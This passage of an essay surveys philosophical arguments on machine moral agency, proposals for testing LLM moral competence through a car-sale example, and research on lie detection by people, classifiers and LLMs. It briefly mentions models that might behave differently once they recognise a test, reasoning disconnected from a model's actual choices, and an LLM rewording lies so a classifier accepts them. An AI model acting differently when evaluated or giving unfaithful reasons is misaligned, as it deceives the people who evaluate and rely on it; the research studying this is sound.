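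Véliz's argument in *Moral zombies* (2021) concerns what happens, or fails to happen, inside the machine, and does not depend on who is listening. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines creatures that behave just as human moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity, protect the vulnerable, and insult and betray people, but they feel no joy in saving a life or guilt about ending one.

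Véliz argues that the idea of a moral zombie being a moral agent is incoherent. Such creatures seem conceivable and would certainly do good and harm, but hurricanes do harm too, and nobody thinks they are moral agents. She considers algorithms partial zombies because they match people in some tasks and feel nothing while performing them. She admits that she cannot prove algorithms feel nothing, but says that she cannot prove it about rocks either, and that anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient has to show it. By sentience she means at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain.

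Véliz argues that a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons as reasons, meaning as things that matter to it. To see why hurting someone matters, the agent needs to know from experience what pain is like. It need not have felt the same pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt some. Véliz also follows David Hume in holding that sentiments, rather than beliefs alone, move people to act morally. Because an algorithm has no sentiments, she argues, its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. It cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

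One of Véliz's examples is a robot that sees a person struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says the person's aching arms are an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. If someone asks a moral zombie to get off their foot because it hurts, it will step off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason they gave. By the same reasoning, the assistant in the car sale might give great weight to the fact that the buyer will be deceived and produce an excellent warning, but it would not matter to the assistant whether she was deceived.

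Véliz considers the objection that intelligence alone might eventually make a machine moral. She replies that psychopaths are often intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but are not moved by them. She claims only that sentience is necessary for morality, and that other things, such as the capacity for guilt and compassion, may be necessary too. The example cannot show that sentience is enough, because psychopaths are sentient.

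Some of what she says about algorithms now looks dated. She writes that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Her examples are systems that pick job candidates, play chess or target advertisements. She also expects a machine to follow proxies for morality, such as a rule against making people cry, which would go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. A current LLM handles the vaccination case without a special rule, and it often changes its advice when a user gives it a relevant consideration. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, note that frontier models can pick out the morally relevant features of unfamiliar cases and govern their behaviour by long, complex written constitutions. None of this shows that anything matters to the models, but it removes the simple contrast between a person who responds to reasons and a machine that follows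 instructions, so the argument has to rest on feeling.

### Moral motivation without feeling

Hume's traditional opponents are the rationalists, of whom Immanuel Kant is the best known. They hold that reason can move a person to do right without help from sentiment. Hildebrand, in *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse*, explains that for Kant a person can act virtuously without feeling any sympathy. If the seller disliked the buyer and told her about the crash only because he owed her the truth, a Kantian would not think less of his honesty. If Kant is right, acting morally does not require sympathy, and a machine's lack of sympathy is little evidence that it can only imitate morality.

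But Kant is difficult to use in defence of moral machines. Ware (2014) points out that Kant repeatedly says moral motivation proceeds from a "feeling of respect", and insists just as often that acting from respect is simply recognising the moral law's authority. *Can practical reason be artificial?* uses the first idea to argue against machines, claiming that a Kantian moral subject needs moral feelings to recognise that the moral law is binding, and that computers have none. *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* replies that people know the law through reason and not through feeling, but grants that respect makes them feel its obligatory character. A rationalist defending the possibility of moral machines therefore has to go beyond Kant's account of human beings and say that humans just happen to need the feeling.

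Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that the moral thinking of high-functioning autistic people supports a Kantian account of moral agency over a Humean one. Kennett reasons that autistic people have difficulty with empathy but do not share the psychopath's indifference to morality, so empathy cannot be what makes people moral. The evidence is less clear than this, because other researchers distinguish working out what someone feels from sharing the feeling, and report that autistic people have trouble with the first and psychopaths with the second. Even if Kennett is right, the argument does not refute Véliz's premise, which requires only some experience of feelings such as pain, pleasure and guilt, and autistic people have these feelings.

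In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disputes that premise. She accepts that moral agents need beliefs, desires and intentions, but denies that these have to be felt. On a popular modern version of Hume's theory, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. A teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the board has a desire, and it need not feel like anything to have it. A machine that believed helping a stranger was right, and desired to do what was right, would then be acting for a moral reason when it helped. Semler can therefore agree with Hume that belief alone doesn't motivate action and still reject Véliz's conclusion.

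This is the most effective reply to the argument about motivation, because it does not require refuting Hume. It does rely on describing desire by its function, and Véliz would object that having a state that drives behaviour is not the same as caring. She objects in much the same way to the "drives" that some AI researchers predict in advanced systems. She considers the word a misleading name for goals that designers have programmed, or that follow from those goals.

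Semler makes a similar case about understanding. She uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, reach the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same in similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. Semler gives the example of Cillian, who learns more about disloyalty when a friend betrays him, but who already understood enough to reason about it and avoid it. By the same argument, an assistant that nobody has betrayed might know enough about deception to see what the seller is doing to the buyer.

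Cillian, however, has felt other kinds of hurt, and Véliz could say that he draws on them. Semler acknowledges this gap. Her claim that a creature could understand morality without ever having felt anything is partly speculative, because nobody has yet met one, but she says she has at least shifted the burden of proof. Her final case is a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know what being hurt feels like. Véliz thinks it is incoherent to call much the same creature responsible. The two philosophers rely on opposite intuitions here, and neither has an argument that should persuade the other.

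Howells-Whitaker and Lazar try to replace feeling with something researchers can test. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens must be able to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They argue that Rawls worried about people who merely comply because such people would defect once it suited them. A commitment to justice must therefore hold across circumstances, including those in which breaking it would be advantageous. A machine without feelings could have such a commitment, and researchers could check for it by varying the circumstances. However, a machine that recognised the test might behave differently in real use. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think today's systems have this commitment.

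This is an attractive account of what makes a citizen reliable, and the buyer would be glad of an assistant that stayed honest however much the seller offered. But it is a limited reply to Véliz. Rawls designed his idea of a person for political purposes, so that people with different theories of the mind could all accept it, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid relying on any such theory. They show that we can have a just society without asking what its members feel. Véliz can agree with that and still say that a reliable zombie does not value anything.

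### What the arguments establish about the assistant

Véliz's main conclusion is that a machine cannot be a moral agent. Sparrow agrees for a different reason. He thinks no decision is a decision *for* a machine, because nobody can make sense of the idea that guilt might blight its life or forgiveness transform it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the same conclusion without appealing to a life or feelings, arguing that responsibility requires an agent whose thoughts mean something to it and who can own its actions as commitments. A thermometer that shows 22°C has no opinion about the temperature, and people supply the meaning. Keshet thinks people supply the meaning of an LLM's sentences too, and that the random element in how it picks words does not amount to choosing. The weak point is the inference from how a model was trained to what it understands, because training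 a model to predict text does not settle what it came to represent in order to predict well.

If any of these arguments works, the assistant is not to blame when it repeats the seller's lie, and the buyer should hold responsible the seller and the people who built and deployed the assistant. Véliz cares more about who is responsible than about the metaphysics, because she fears that calling algorithms moral agents would let their makers escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful, but it does not show that algorithms are not moral agents. Advice can also be good when its source bears no responsibility, as when a road sign warns drivers of a cliff.

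Véliz gives stronger support than Sparrow to the claim that a machine cannot understand morality. Her premise is that one must have felt pain to know what it is to inflict it. If true, this would rule out understanding as well as agency. Sparrow argues that people could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies. But people can compare what two assistants notice in the same car sale, and how good their advice turns out to be. If Sparrow replies that this measures reliability and not wisdom, he is assuming that wisdom requires a human kind of life, which is the point in dispute.

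Neither argument shows that a machine cannot persuade. Véliz does not claim this, and her own thought experiment suggests that a machine could. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a person would, so a zombie uncle who told the same story with the same catch in his voice would persuade the seller as well as the real one. Sparrow comes closer to the claim when he calls theoretical advice inert, but he says only that it is inert all too often, and experiments are needed to test that. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced people's verdicts on sacrificing one life to save five.

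There is also evidence that some people use AI much as Adam did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which users repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable. It told them what they should and must do, and they frequently adopted its standards without independent moral reasoning. This would dismay Sparrow, but it is consistent with his argument. He never doubted that Adam would follow the app, and he objects that Adam was wrong to rely on it in that way. His objection is best read as a claim about what kind of persuasion a machine is entitled to use, and it counts most heavily against an assistant that persuades people by sounding knowledgeable.

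### What a perfect record would show

Suppose the assistant went through a thousand car sales, spotted every lie, accused no honest seller, and persuaded most of the liars to tell the truth. Sparrow and Véliz could both welcome this. For Sparrow, the assistant would be like a very good book that supplied the right passage when it was needed. The sellers would have done the moral thinking, with help from the many people whose experience went into the training text. Véliz would see the assistant as a good tool and give the credit to its designers.

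*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes a compatible position on current LLMs. It argues that they lack moral competence if such competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, but that how well they use morally relevant information is a separate question worth asking.

No amount of good advice from a machine would change the sceptics' minds, but they do describe what might. Véliz allows that machines may one day have values of their own, but only if they become sentient, which may require a body. Sparrow says that before anyone could credit a machine with remorse, it would need a face and body as expressive as a human's and would have to share people's daily lives. He suspects that by then it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

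## The view that the reasons must do the work

People who hold the middle view want to know whether the facts that make the seller's lie wrong are also the facts that lead the assistant to object to it. An assistant that tossed a coin and happened to recommend disclosing the crash would have given good advice without any competence. They do not require a machine to have feelings or a human kind of life. They agree with the sceptics that good moral advice can come from an imitation, but they think researchers can find out whether it does.

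The main statement of this view is *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, which the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published in Nature in 2026. They are interested in competence partly for practical reasons. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, they think that showing competence is likely to be the best evidence for "reliable moral performance at scale". Researchers can't test an assistant on every car sale it will handle, but if they knew that it objects to lies because buyers rely on the answers, they could expect it to object in untested sales too.

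### Three difficulties

Suppose a woman asks an LLM whether she may tell her grandmother that she loves an ugly home-made jumper. It replies that a small kindness will probably do no harm, but that she should think about what she will say when the next jumper arrives. This is sensible advice, but advice columns have printed versions of it for decades. We therefore can't tell from the reply whether the LLM weighed the grandmother's feelings against the value of an honest answer or reproduced what people usually write about unwanted presents. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

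They respond with adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases to detect imitation. A Spanish news article, Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, describes one of their examples, in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The story resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different. A machine that condemned the donation as incest might be reacting only to words that people associate with a taboo. A case like this becomes less useful once researchers publish it, because later models may be trained on the discussion.

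The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many interacting considerations bear on whether a lie is wrong. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which people usually condemn but tend to accept when the lie protects a surprise party. Other features, such as the day of the week, are irrelevant. An LLM's verdict may shift in response to relevant or irrelevant features, and Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to answer briefly in their own words or pick from a list. Which features are relevant also depends on the case. The season makes no difference to whether the seller may lie about the crash, but it would matter if he were hiding a broken heater.

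The last difficulty is pluralism. In some households, a guest who calls a dull meal delicious is just being polite, and the host does not treat the remark as a report. In others, the same remark is insincere. A person can be morally competent with one coherent view of polite falsehoods, but an LLM talks to people from both kinds of household. As Okdiario explains, Haas and colleagues therefore expect something different from an LLM, such as setting out the range of answers a particular community would find reasonable, or changing its moral framework when a user specifies a cultural or professional setting.

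This makes testing harder, because a machine that gives the two hosts different advice may understand their customs or may just be agreeing with whoever is asking. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may eventually need to work together to develop tests for particular cultures. Pluralism does little to help the car seller, though, because neither he nor the buyer took "No, never" as a pleasantry.

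### A test for the car sale

Haas and colleagues propose sets of closely matched cases, in which researchers change one detail at a time. Only some of these changes should affect the verdict. For the car sale, researchers could start with the case in which the assistant has the garage's invoice and the seller asks it to write to the buyer confirming that the car has never been in an accident. A competent assistant would refuse and explain why.

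| Change to the case | What a competent assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The invoice turns out to be for someone else's car, and this one never crashed | Drop the objection and write the message |
| The damage ranges from a scratched bumper to a frame that may give way | Object throughout, perhaps more strongly as the danger grows |
| The sale is on a Tuesday, not a Monday | Give the same advice |
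| The assistant must pick from a list of replies | Give the same advice |
| The car never crashed, but the seller invents a crash to put off a buyer he dislikes | Object to the lie, without urging him to admit to a crash |

The last row is the adversarial one. Stories about lying car sellers usually involve hidden damage, so an assistant that relied on that pattern would probably get this row wrong.

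The researchers would have to run each version many times, since an LLM can give different answers to the same question. Libert and colleagues ran the main versions of their own scenarios 100 times each. They also included a series of cases with rising stakes, like the one in the second row. They allow a model to keep its verdict throughout or change it at some threshold, but count going back and forth as a failure.

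Both kinds of change are needed. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that a model which always gave the same generic answer would be perfectly stable but have no moral sensitivity. An assistant that told every seller "Honesty is the best policy" would pass the Tuesday test but fail when the invoice belonged to another car, because it would still lecture a man who had told the truth.

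A truly irrelevant detail can be surprisingly hard to find. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models blamed the narrator of a story more when the researchers added self-critical language to the narrator's account. The models may have been reacting to style, but self-criticism is also evidence of what a person believes, as when the seller tells the assistant, "I know I'm being awful, but please just say never". Someone other than the test's designer should therefore check the changes, as two experts did with a sample of the details that Kilov and colleagues added to their cases.

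Another approach is to question the machine. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, identify the type of argument a model gives, ask it the standard critical questions for that type, and score its defence, whatever its verdict. If the assistant argued that the buyer might be hurt in a collision, they would ask how likely that was and whether anything else could prevent it. They expect an imitation to fail when someone challenges the individual steps of its argument. This test is less convincing than changing the facts of the case, because the training text is full of rebuttals as well as arguments, and an LLM could imitate both.

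### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of LLMs and found that all but one scored the models' verdicts. In 52 of the papers, researchers compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd-workers or experts. Researchers asked for justifications in only 33, and none of them investigated whether a model had actually based its verdict on the justification it gave.

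Snoswell and colleagues doubt that a reference standard of this kind can exist for most moral problems, because reasonable people disagree about them. Combining people's judgements does not solve this, since different methods give different results and the combined judgements may contradict one another. Snoswell and colleagues prefer the standard that people in a diverse society apply to each other. Under this standard, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes.

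They also object that the researchers have usually picked out the morally relevant facts before giving the model the case. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. The sentence "A seller hides a crash from a buyer who trusts him" almost states that the seller did wrong. The assistant in the car sale would have to find the invoice among insurance letters and messages about floor mats, and realise that it mattered.

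On this view, reasons are valuable because they commit the speaker to similar answers in similar cases. If the assistant tells the seller that the buyer deserves a true answer because she cannot inspect the frame herself, it should say much the same to a landlord whose tenant cannot inspect the wiring. Other people can then predict what it will do. Without that commitment, a justification is only pleasant writing. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for high-minded language that is disconnected from the model's choice of action, and suggests testing for it with dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding answer is wrong.

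Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, make a related complaint. They distinguish values, the broad things people care about, from norms, by which they mean the principles that turn those values into a judgement. (This is narrower than the sense of "norm" that covers any group's shared rules.) They define two tasks:

- **The value problem:** for a moral question *q* and a population *π*, predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgements *j* that the population would give.
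- **The norm problem:** for a question *q* and an ethical theory *T*, produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of *q*.

A machine could solve either problem without the other. It might correctly predict that nine people in ten will condemn the seller without being able to argue for that judgment, or it might argue validly from a theory to a conclusion that hardly anyone shares. Kierans and colleagues say that existing tests concentrate on values and often treat a good result as evidence about norms. We could know that a machine gives weight to harm, for example, without knowing what it would do about the lie. A utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian would ask whether the seller was treating the buyer merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a compassionate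 person would do.

They are right that predicting opinions is different from reasoning, but they require too much of the assistant when they ask it to derive a verdict from a named theory. The seller's sister can see that the buyer is relying on her brother without being a Kantian or a utilitarian, and people who hold either theory could accept her point. Haas and colleagues ask only that the verdict be based on morally relevant considerations, which is closer to what people expect of one another.

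### People make up reasons too

One objection is that human beings would often fail these tests. People act on impulse or self-interest, then invent a respectable reason and believe it, which psychologists call confabulation. The seller, for example, may sincerely say that he kept quiet about the crash to spare the buyer needless worry. People are not very consistent either. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a comparison between people and two LLMs. People's answers about abstract values accounted for only 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, and the LLMs' answers accounted for even less. There may be no competent agents if competence requires that an agent's stated reasons always produce its verdicts.

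*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this kind of double standard under the name "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that poor performance can hide real competence. Psychologists recognise that a person may pass a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, or fail it from panic despite knowing the subject well, but researchers who study LLMs usually worry only about undeserved passes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that test conditions can also be unequal, since human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. Zhu and Lazar argue that some of the evidence of poor moral reasoning in LLMs comes from how researchers asked for the reasoning and marked it.

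These points support giving people and machines the same test under similar conditions, with the pass mark set at what competent people achieve, but they do not show that the reasons behind a judgement are unimportant. If the seller made up his concern for the buyer's peace of mind, he did not show moral competence on that occasion, whatever he believes about himself, and the same standard applies to the assistant.

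A reason that someone makes up after acting can also start to guide what they do later. Suppose the sister once told a buyer the truth because she was afraid of being caught, but said it was because buyers rely on sellers. If she later discloses a fault that nobody could have traced to her, the reason she gave has become one she acts on. Snoswell and colleagues' idea of reasons as commitments allows for this. Researchers can check for it in a machine by giving it a later case where the same reason applies but acting on it would be inconvenient.

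There is still a case for being stricter with machines in practice, because a single model may advise millions of people, and a flaw in it would recur across all their conversations. This is a reason to demand more evidence before relying on a machine, but it does not change what moral competence is.

### Whether behaviour can reveal a reason

A more difficult objection is that behaviour may never show which reason an assistant acted on. An assistant that drops its objection when the invoice turns out to belong to another car may be responding to the seller's honesty, or it may have learned that the words "wrong invoice" usually come before an apology. Any finite set of answers fits more than one explanation. Libert and colleagues face a version of this problem when they interpret erratic verdicts. A model may have a settled policy that its sensitivity to wording obscures, or it may have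 no policy beyond that sensitivity. They say their data fit both hypotheses.

Further tests can rule out particular rival explanations. If researchers suspect that the assistant is reacting to the phrase "wrong invoice", they can describe the mix-up without those words. The results never amount to proof, but people don't have proof of one another's motives either.

Libert and colleagues try to avoid the problem by defining a form of moral competence through behaviour alone. The model's verdicts must be stable under rewording, respond in an orderly way to rising stakes, and not be close to a coin flip. The model must also never choose an option when everyone affected prefers another that the relevant authorities permit. They rightly call these conditions a floor, since an assistant that helped every seller to lie, however the request was worded and whatever the danger, could meet the first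 three.

Researchers can also alter the chain of reasoning that many LLMs write out before they answer. *RFEval* (2026) counts that reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and causally influences it. Researchers test for this influence by inserting different reasoning and seeing whether anything changes. In the car sale, they could replace the assistant's sentence "The buyer has no other way of finding out" with "The buyer has already read the invoice". If the assistant still gave exactly the same warning, its original sentence probably had no influence on that warning.

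This is the best reply to the objection, because it tests what produces the answer rather than relying only on a pattern in the answers. It is still incomplete, because a change shows that the written reasoning had some influence, but bad reasons can influence an answer as easily as good ones. Studying a model's internal workings might eventually help, although Henselmans and colleagues say current methods cannot confirm that a verdict rests on morally important considerations.

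No experiment can determine which considerations those are. Before any of these tests can begin, someone has to decide that the buyer's reliance counts and the day of the week does not. Few people would dispute which considerations count for a lie about a damaged car, but they might for insincere compliments about dinner. In that case, a machine could fail the test only because its standards of politeness differ from its examiners'.

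### How far a pass would go

On this view, an assistant that passed a wide range of such tests would deserve to be called "morally competent", at least for the kinds of case tested. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he told UAB Reporter that future ones might be. Passing the tests would give the buyer a reason to trust the assistant in an unusual sale, which a record of good answers to familiar questions would not.

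The tests would have to cover conduct as well as analysis. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model's ability to reason about written cases does not prove that it is competent in practice, and Snoswell and colleagues say that LLMs' understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether they behave accordingly. If an assistant argued for honesty and then wrote a misleading advertisement, its reasons would be guiding only its explanations.

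Véliz could accept every result and still deny that the buyer's trust matters to the assistant. Haas and colleagues' definition requires only that the buyer's trust affect what the assistant says and does, not that it matter in her sense.

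## Whether a machine can tell a lie from the truth

The assistant has to notice the seller's lie before it can talk him out of it. That is fairly easy if it has the garage's invoice, but harder if it has only his words. People are bad at detecting lies from words alone, and most research on lie detection is about this harder task.

### How well people do it

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe statements whether or not they were true, which psychologists call *truth bias*.

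People detect lies poorly because the behaviours that accompany lying are weak evidence of it. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) found little support for the popular explanation that people look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes. Eye contact correlated only weakly (−0.15) with whether judges thought someone was lying. Judges relied more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent, and the behaviours that made them suspicious were largely the ones that do accompany lying. *Deceptively simple* summarises an earlier analysis of 158 possible cues. A few, such as vocal pitch, had some connection with lying, but they vary so much between people, and within one person who is telling the truth, that they are almost useless for catching a liar.

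In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), the communication researcher Timothy Levine sets out his truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion. His favourite example is psychology experiments in which an assistant poses as a fellow participant. Real participants almost never suspect this, so they detect the deception close to 0% of the time. Judges in lie-detection studies do better partly because the researcher's question has already made them suspicious. But suspicion alone doesn't make people more accurate overall, because they catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

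Levine thinks it is sensible to believe people by default, since most of what people tell one another is honest. He also points out that people judging honesty agree about whom to believe. Nearly everyone misjudges smooth liars and awkward but honest people. If a buyer brought three friends to meet a charming but dishonest seller, the friends might therefore be fooled too.

### How a text classifier works

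A computer might be able to combine many faint cues more consistently than a person can. Researchers usually test this with a text classifier, a program that sorts statements into lies and truths. They build the classifier in four steps.

Researchers begin by collecting statements and labelling each as a lie or a truth. They might ask 500 car owners to describe their cars honestly and another 500 to hide a serious fault. The labels are only as accurate as the *ground truth*, the researchers' independent knowledge of whether each statement was a lie.

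Next, they turn each statement into a list of numbers. These can be simple counts, such as how often the owner says "I" or mentions a place or a date. A language model can also produce a long list, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

They then train a model on the numbers. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each number *x* a weight *w* and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

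P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training adjusts the weights, and the constant *b*, until the labelled lies tend to get high probabilities and the labelled truths low ones. If honest owners mention more dates than dishonest ones, the weight for dates becomes negative, and each date in a statement lowers the estimated probability that it is a lie.

Finally, they test the model on statements it did not see in training, because a model can do well on familiar statements by memorising their quirks. They can hold back part of the original collection or use a separate one. A separate collection is the harder test. All 1,000 descriptions in the example came from the same people answering the same request, and a real advertisement would differ from them in many ways unrelated to honesty.

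### Twenty-five years of classifiers

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this research, covering 6,136 models. They combined the accuracy figures for 3,653 of the models and estimated an average of 74.4% for tests with equal numbers of lies and truths (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This is about 20 percentage points better than people manage unaided.

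More advanced methods have barely improved on that. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues found that embeddings were only 1.5 points more accurate than simple word-based features. Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, did 3.5 points better than older statistical models. LLMs did 1.2 points worse than the older models, though researchers had mostly given them instructions without training them on examples of lies.

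Data quality mattered more, and it was often poor. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Another 110 relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, although people often build lies out of true memories. In 75 reports, researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes only from other people's impressions. A classifier trained on impressions will learn what people think lies sound like, and people are right about lies only slightly more often than chance.

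Two findings suggest that 74.4% is too high for a case like the car sale. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher when researchers had assigned people to lie but could not verify the statements than when the statements were verifiable. Accuracy also fell by 4.7 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, which they did for only 24% of the models. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which classifiers trained to recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements of intention.

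The range of lies was also narrow. About 42% of the reports were about fake reviews, and 82% used English. The most frequently reused data are hotel reviews, with the genuine ones taken from TripAdvisor and the fake ones written by paid online workers. A classifier can therefore do well on these reviews by learning how the two groups write, which would not help it detect a used-car seller's lies.

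### LLMs without training

An LLM-based assistant would probably have no special training in lie detection. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four such models on 700 statements, half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game.

Each model also judged every statement under the guidance of seven theories of deception, one at a time, to see whether the theories helped. In half the trials, a program also searched the theory's main publications for relevant passages and gave them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This produced 39,200 judgements (700 statements × 7 theories × 4 models × 2 conditions).

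The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, almost exactly the human figure. Accuracy varied little between theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements that the models called true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. It was highest under truth-default theory, which holds that most people are honest, and lowest under the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that anyone could check. The theories did little to help the models tell lies from truths, but they changed which answer the models gave by default when they could not tell. Two assistants with different theories could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same message from the seller, without much evidence for either.

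Stronger models have appeared since, so 54.6% is not a limit on what LLMs can do. But fluency and a reading list were not enough for these four models to tell lies from the truth reliably.

Training partly explains the difference between this figure and 74.4%. A trained classifier has seen hundreds or thousands of labelled lies of the kind in the test, while an untrained LLM has to rely on general ideas about how liars talk. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches using the same models, either giving each model a few labelled examples along with the question or fine-tuning it (training it further on labelled statements). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models read only text.

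| Model | Court testimony | Descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, a few examples | 71.7 | 57.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 69.6 | 57.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 2, a few examples | 71.7 | 55.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | 79.6 | 55.7 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot with hotel reviews, where the lies and truths came from different sources. It helped much less with the other statements, and for Llama 3.1 it made almost no difference. Some of the advantage of trained classifiers therefore probably comes from learning the features of a particular dataset rather than those of lying in general.

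The untrained models' explanations show that they tended instead to treat detail as a sign of truth and vagueness as a sign of deceit. When Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in judging someone's description of another person, it always concluded that the speaker was lying, and it was wrong in 11 of 16 cases. One speaker had explained that friends stopped seeing a man because of "that whole reason", which is how people talk when they are annoyed. A car seller who says "it had some work done a while back" may be hiding a crash, or he may just remember repairs poorly.

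### Reworded statements, video and audio

A classifier that uses only wording is also easy to mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained one on short personal stories, which it classified with 78% accuracy. They then chose stories that it had labelled correctly and confidently, and asked people and the LLM Llama 3.3 to rewrite them so that the label changed but the meaning did not. The rewriters had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label after each.

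The LLM got the classifier to accept 90.6% of the lies as true, while people got it to accept 52.7%. The LLM was very bad at making true stories look like lies, succeeding with only 4.2% of them, compared with 52.2% for people. People changed their style to suit the goal, whereas the LLM made similar changes for both goals, and the classifier associated those changes with truth.

Even when the researchers simply asked the LLM to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true after a single attempt. Some of these might have changed category after any alteration, because the researchers had picked stories with extreme scores. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing reversed the classification of only 0.8% of the true stories. Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier, and others may be harder to fool. Still, a seller who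 asks an AI assistant to tidy up a dishonest advertisement may unintentionally make the lie harder to detect.

Miah and colleagues tested whether LLMs could detect lies from video and audio, using 121 clips from real trials and 320 recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked. With no examples to learn from, two models given only the video were right 51% to 52% of the time on the trials and about 50% of the time on the descriptions. A model given only the audio was right 67% of the time on the trials and 49% on the descriptions. The models also missed visual details. One reported that a witness made minimal hand gestures when human annotators had recorded complex hand movements.

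A smaller neural network that the researchers trained on the trial videos did much better, with 82% accuracy from the pictures alone. But the labels were unreliable, because the dataset's creators had counted a guilty verdict as evidence of lying and an acquittal or exoneration as evidence of honesty. The network may have learned to recognise people whom juries convict. On the descriptions, where the researchers who made the recordings had told each speaker when to lie, the same kind of network scored only 54% from the pictures.

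### Why most accusations could be wrong

The studies above mostly used equal numbers of lies and truths. The share of statements that are lies, called the *base rate*, is lower in ordinary life, and this makes accusations much less reliable.

Suppose that sellers make 1,000 statements and 100 of them are lies. A detector that is right 74% of the time about both lies and truths would sort them as follows:

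| | Lies | Truths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "lie" | 74 | 234 | 308 |
| Detector says "truth" | 26 | 666 | 692 |

It catches 74 of the 100 lies, but it also accuses 26% of the 900 honest statements, which is 234. Only 74 of its 308 accusations are correct, or about 24%. More generally, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of lies that a detector catches and *f* the share of truths that it wrongly flags, the share of its accusations that are correct is

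*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If half the statements were lies, 74% of the same detector's accusations would be correct. If only 1 in 100 were a lie, under 3% would be. People do worse than the detector on the 1,000 statements. At Bond and DePaulo's averages, a person would make 398 accusations, and 47 of them (12%) would be correct. Accusing sellers at random would be right 10% of the time.

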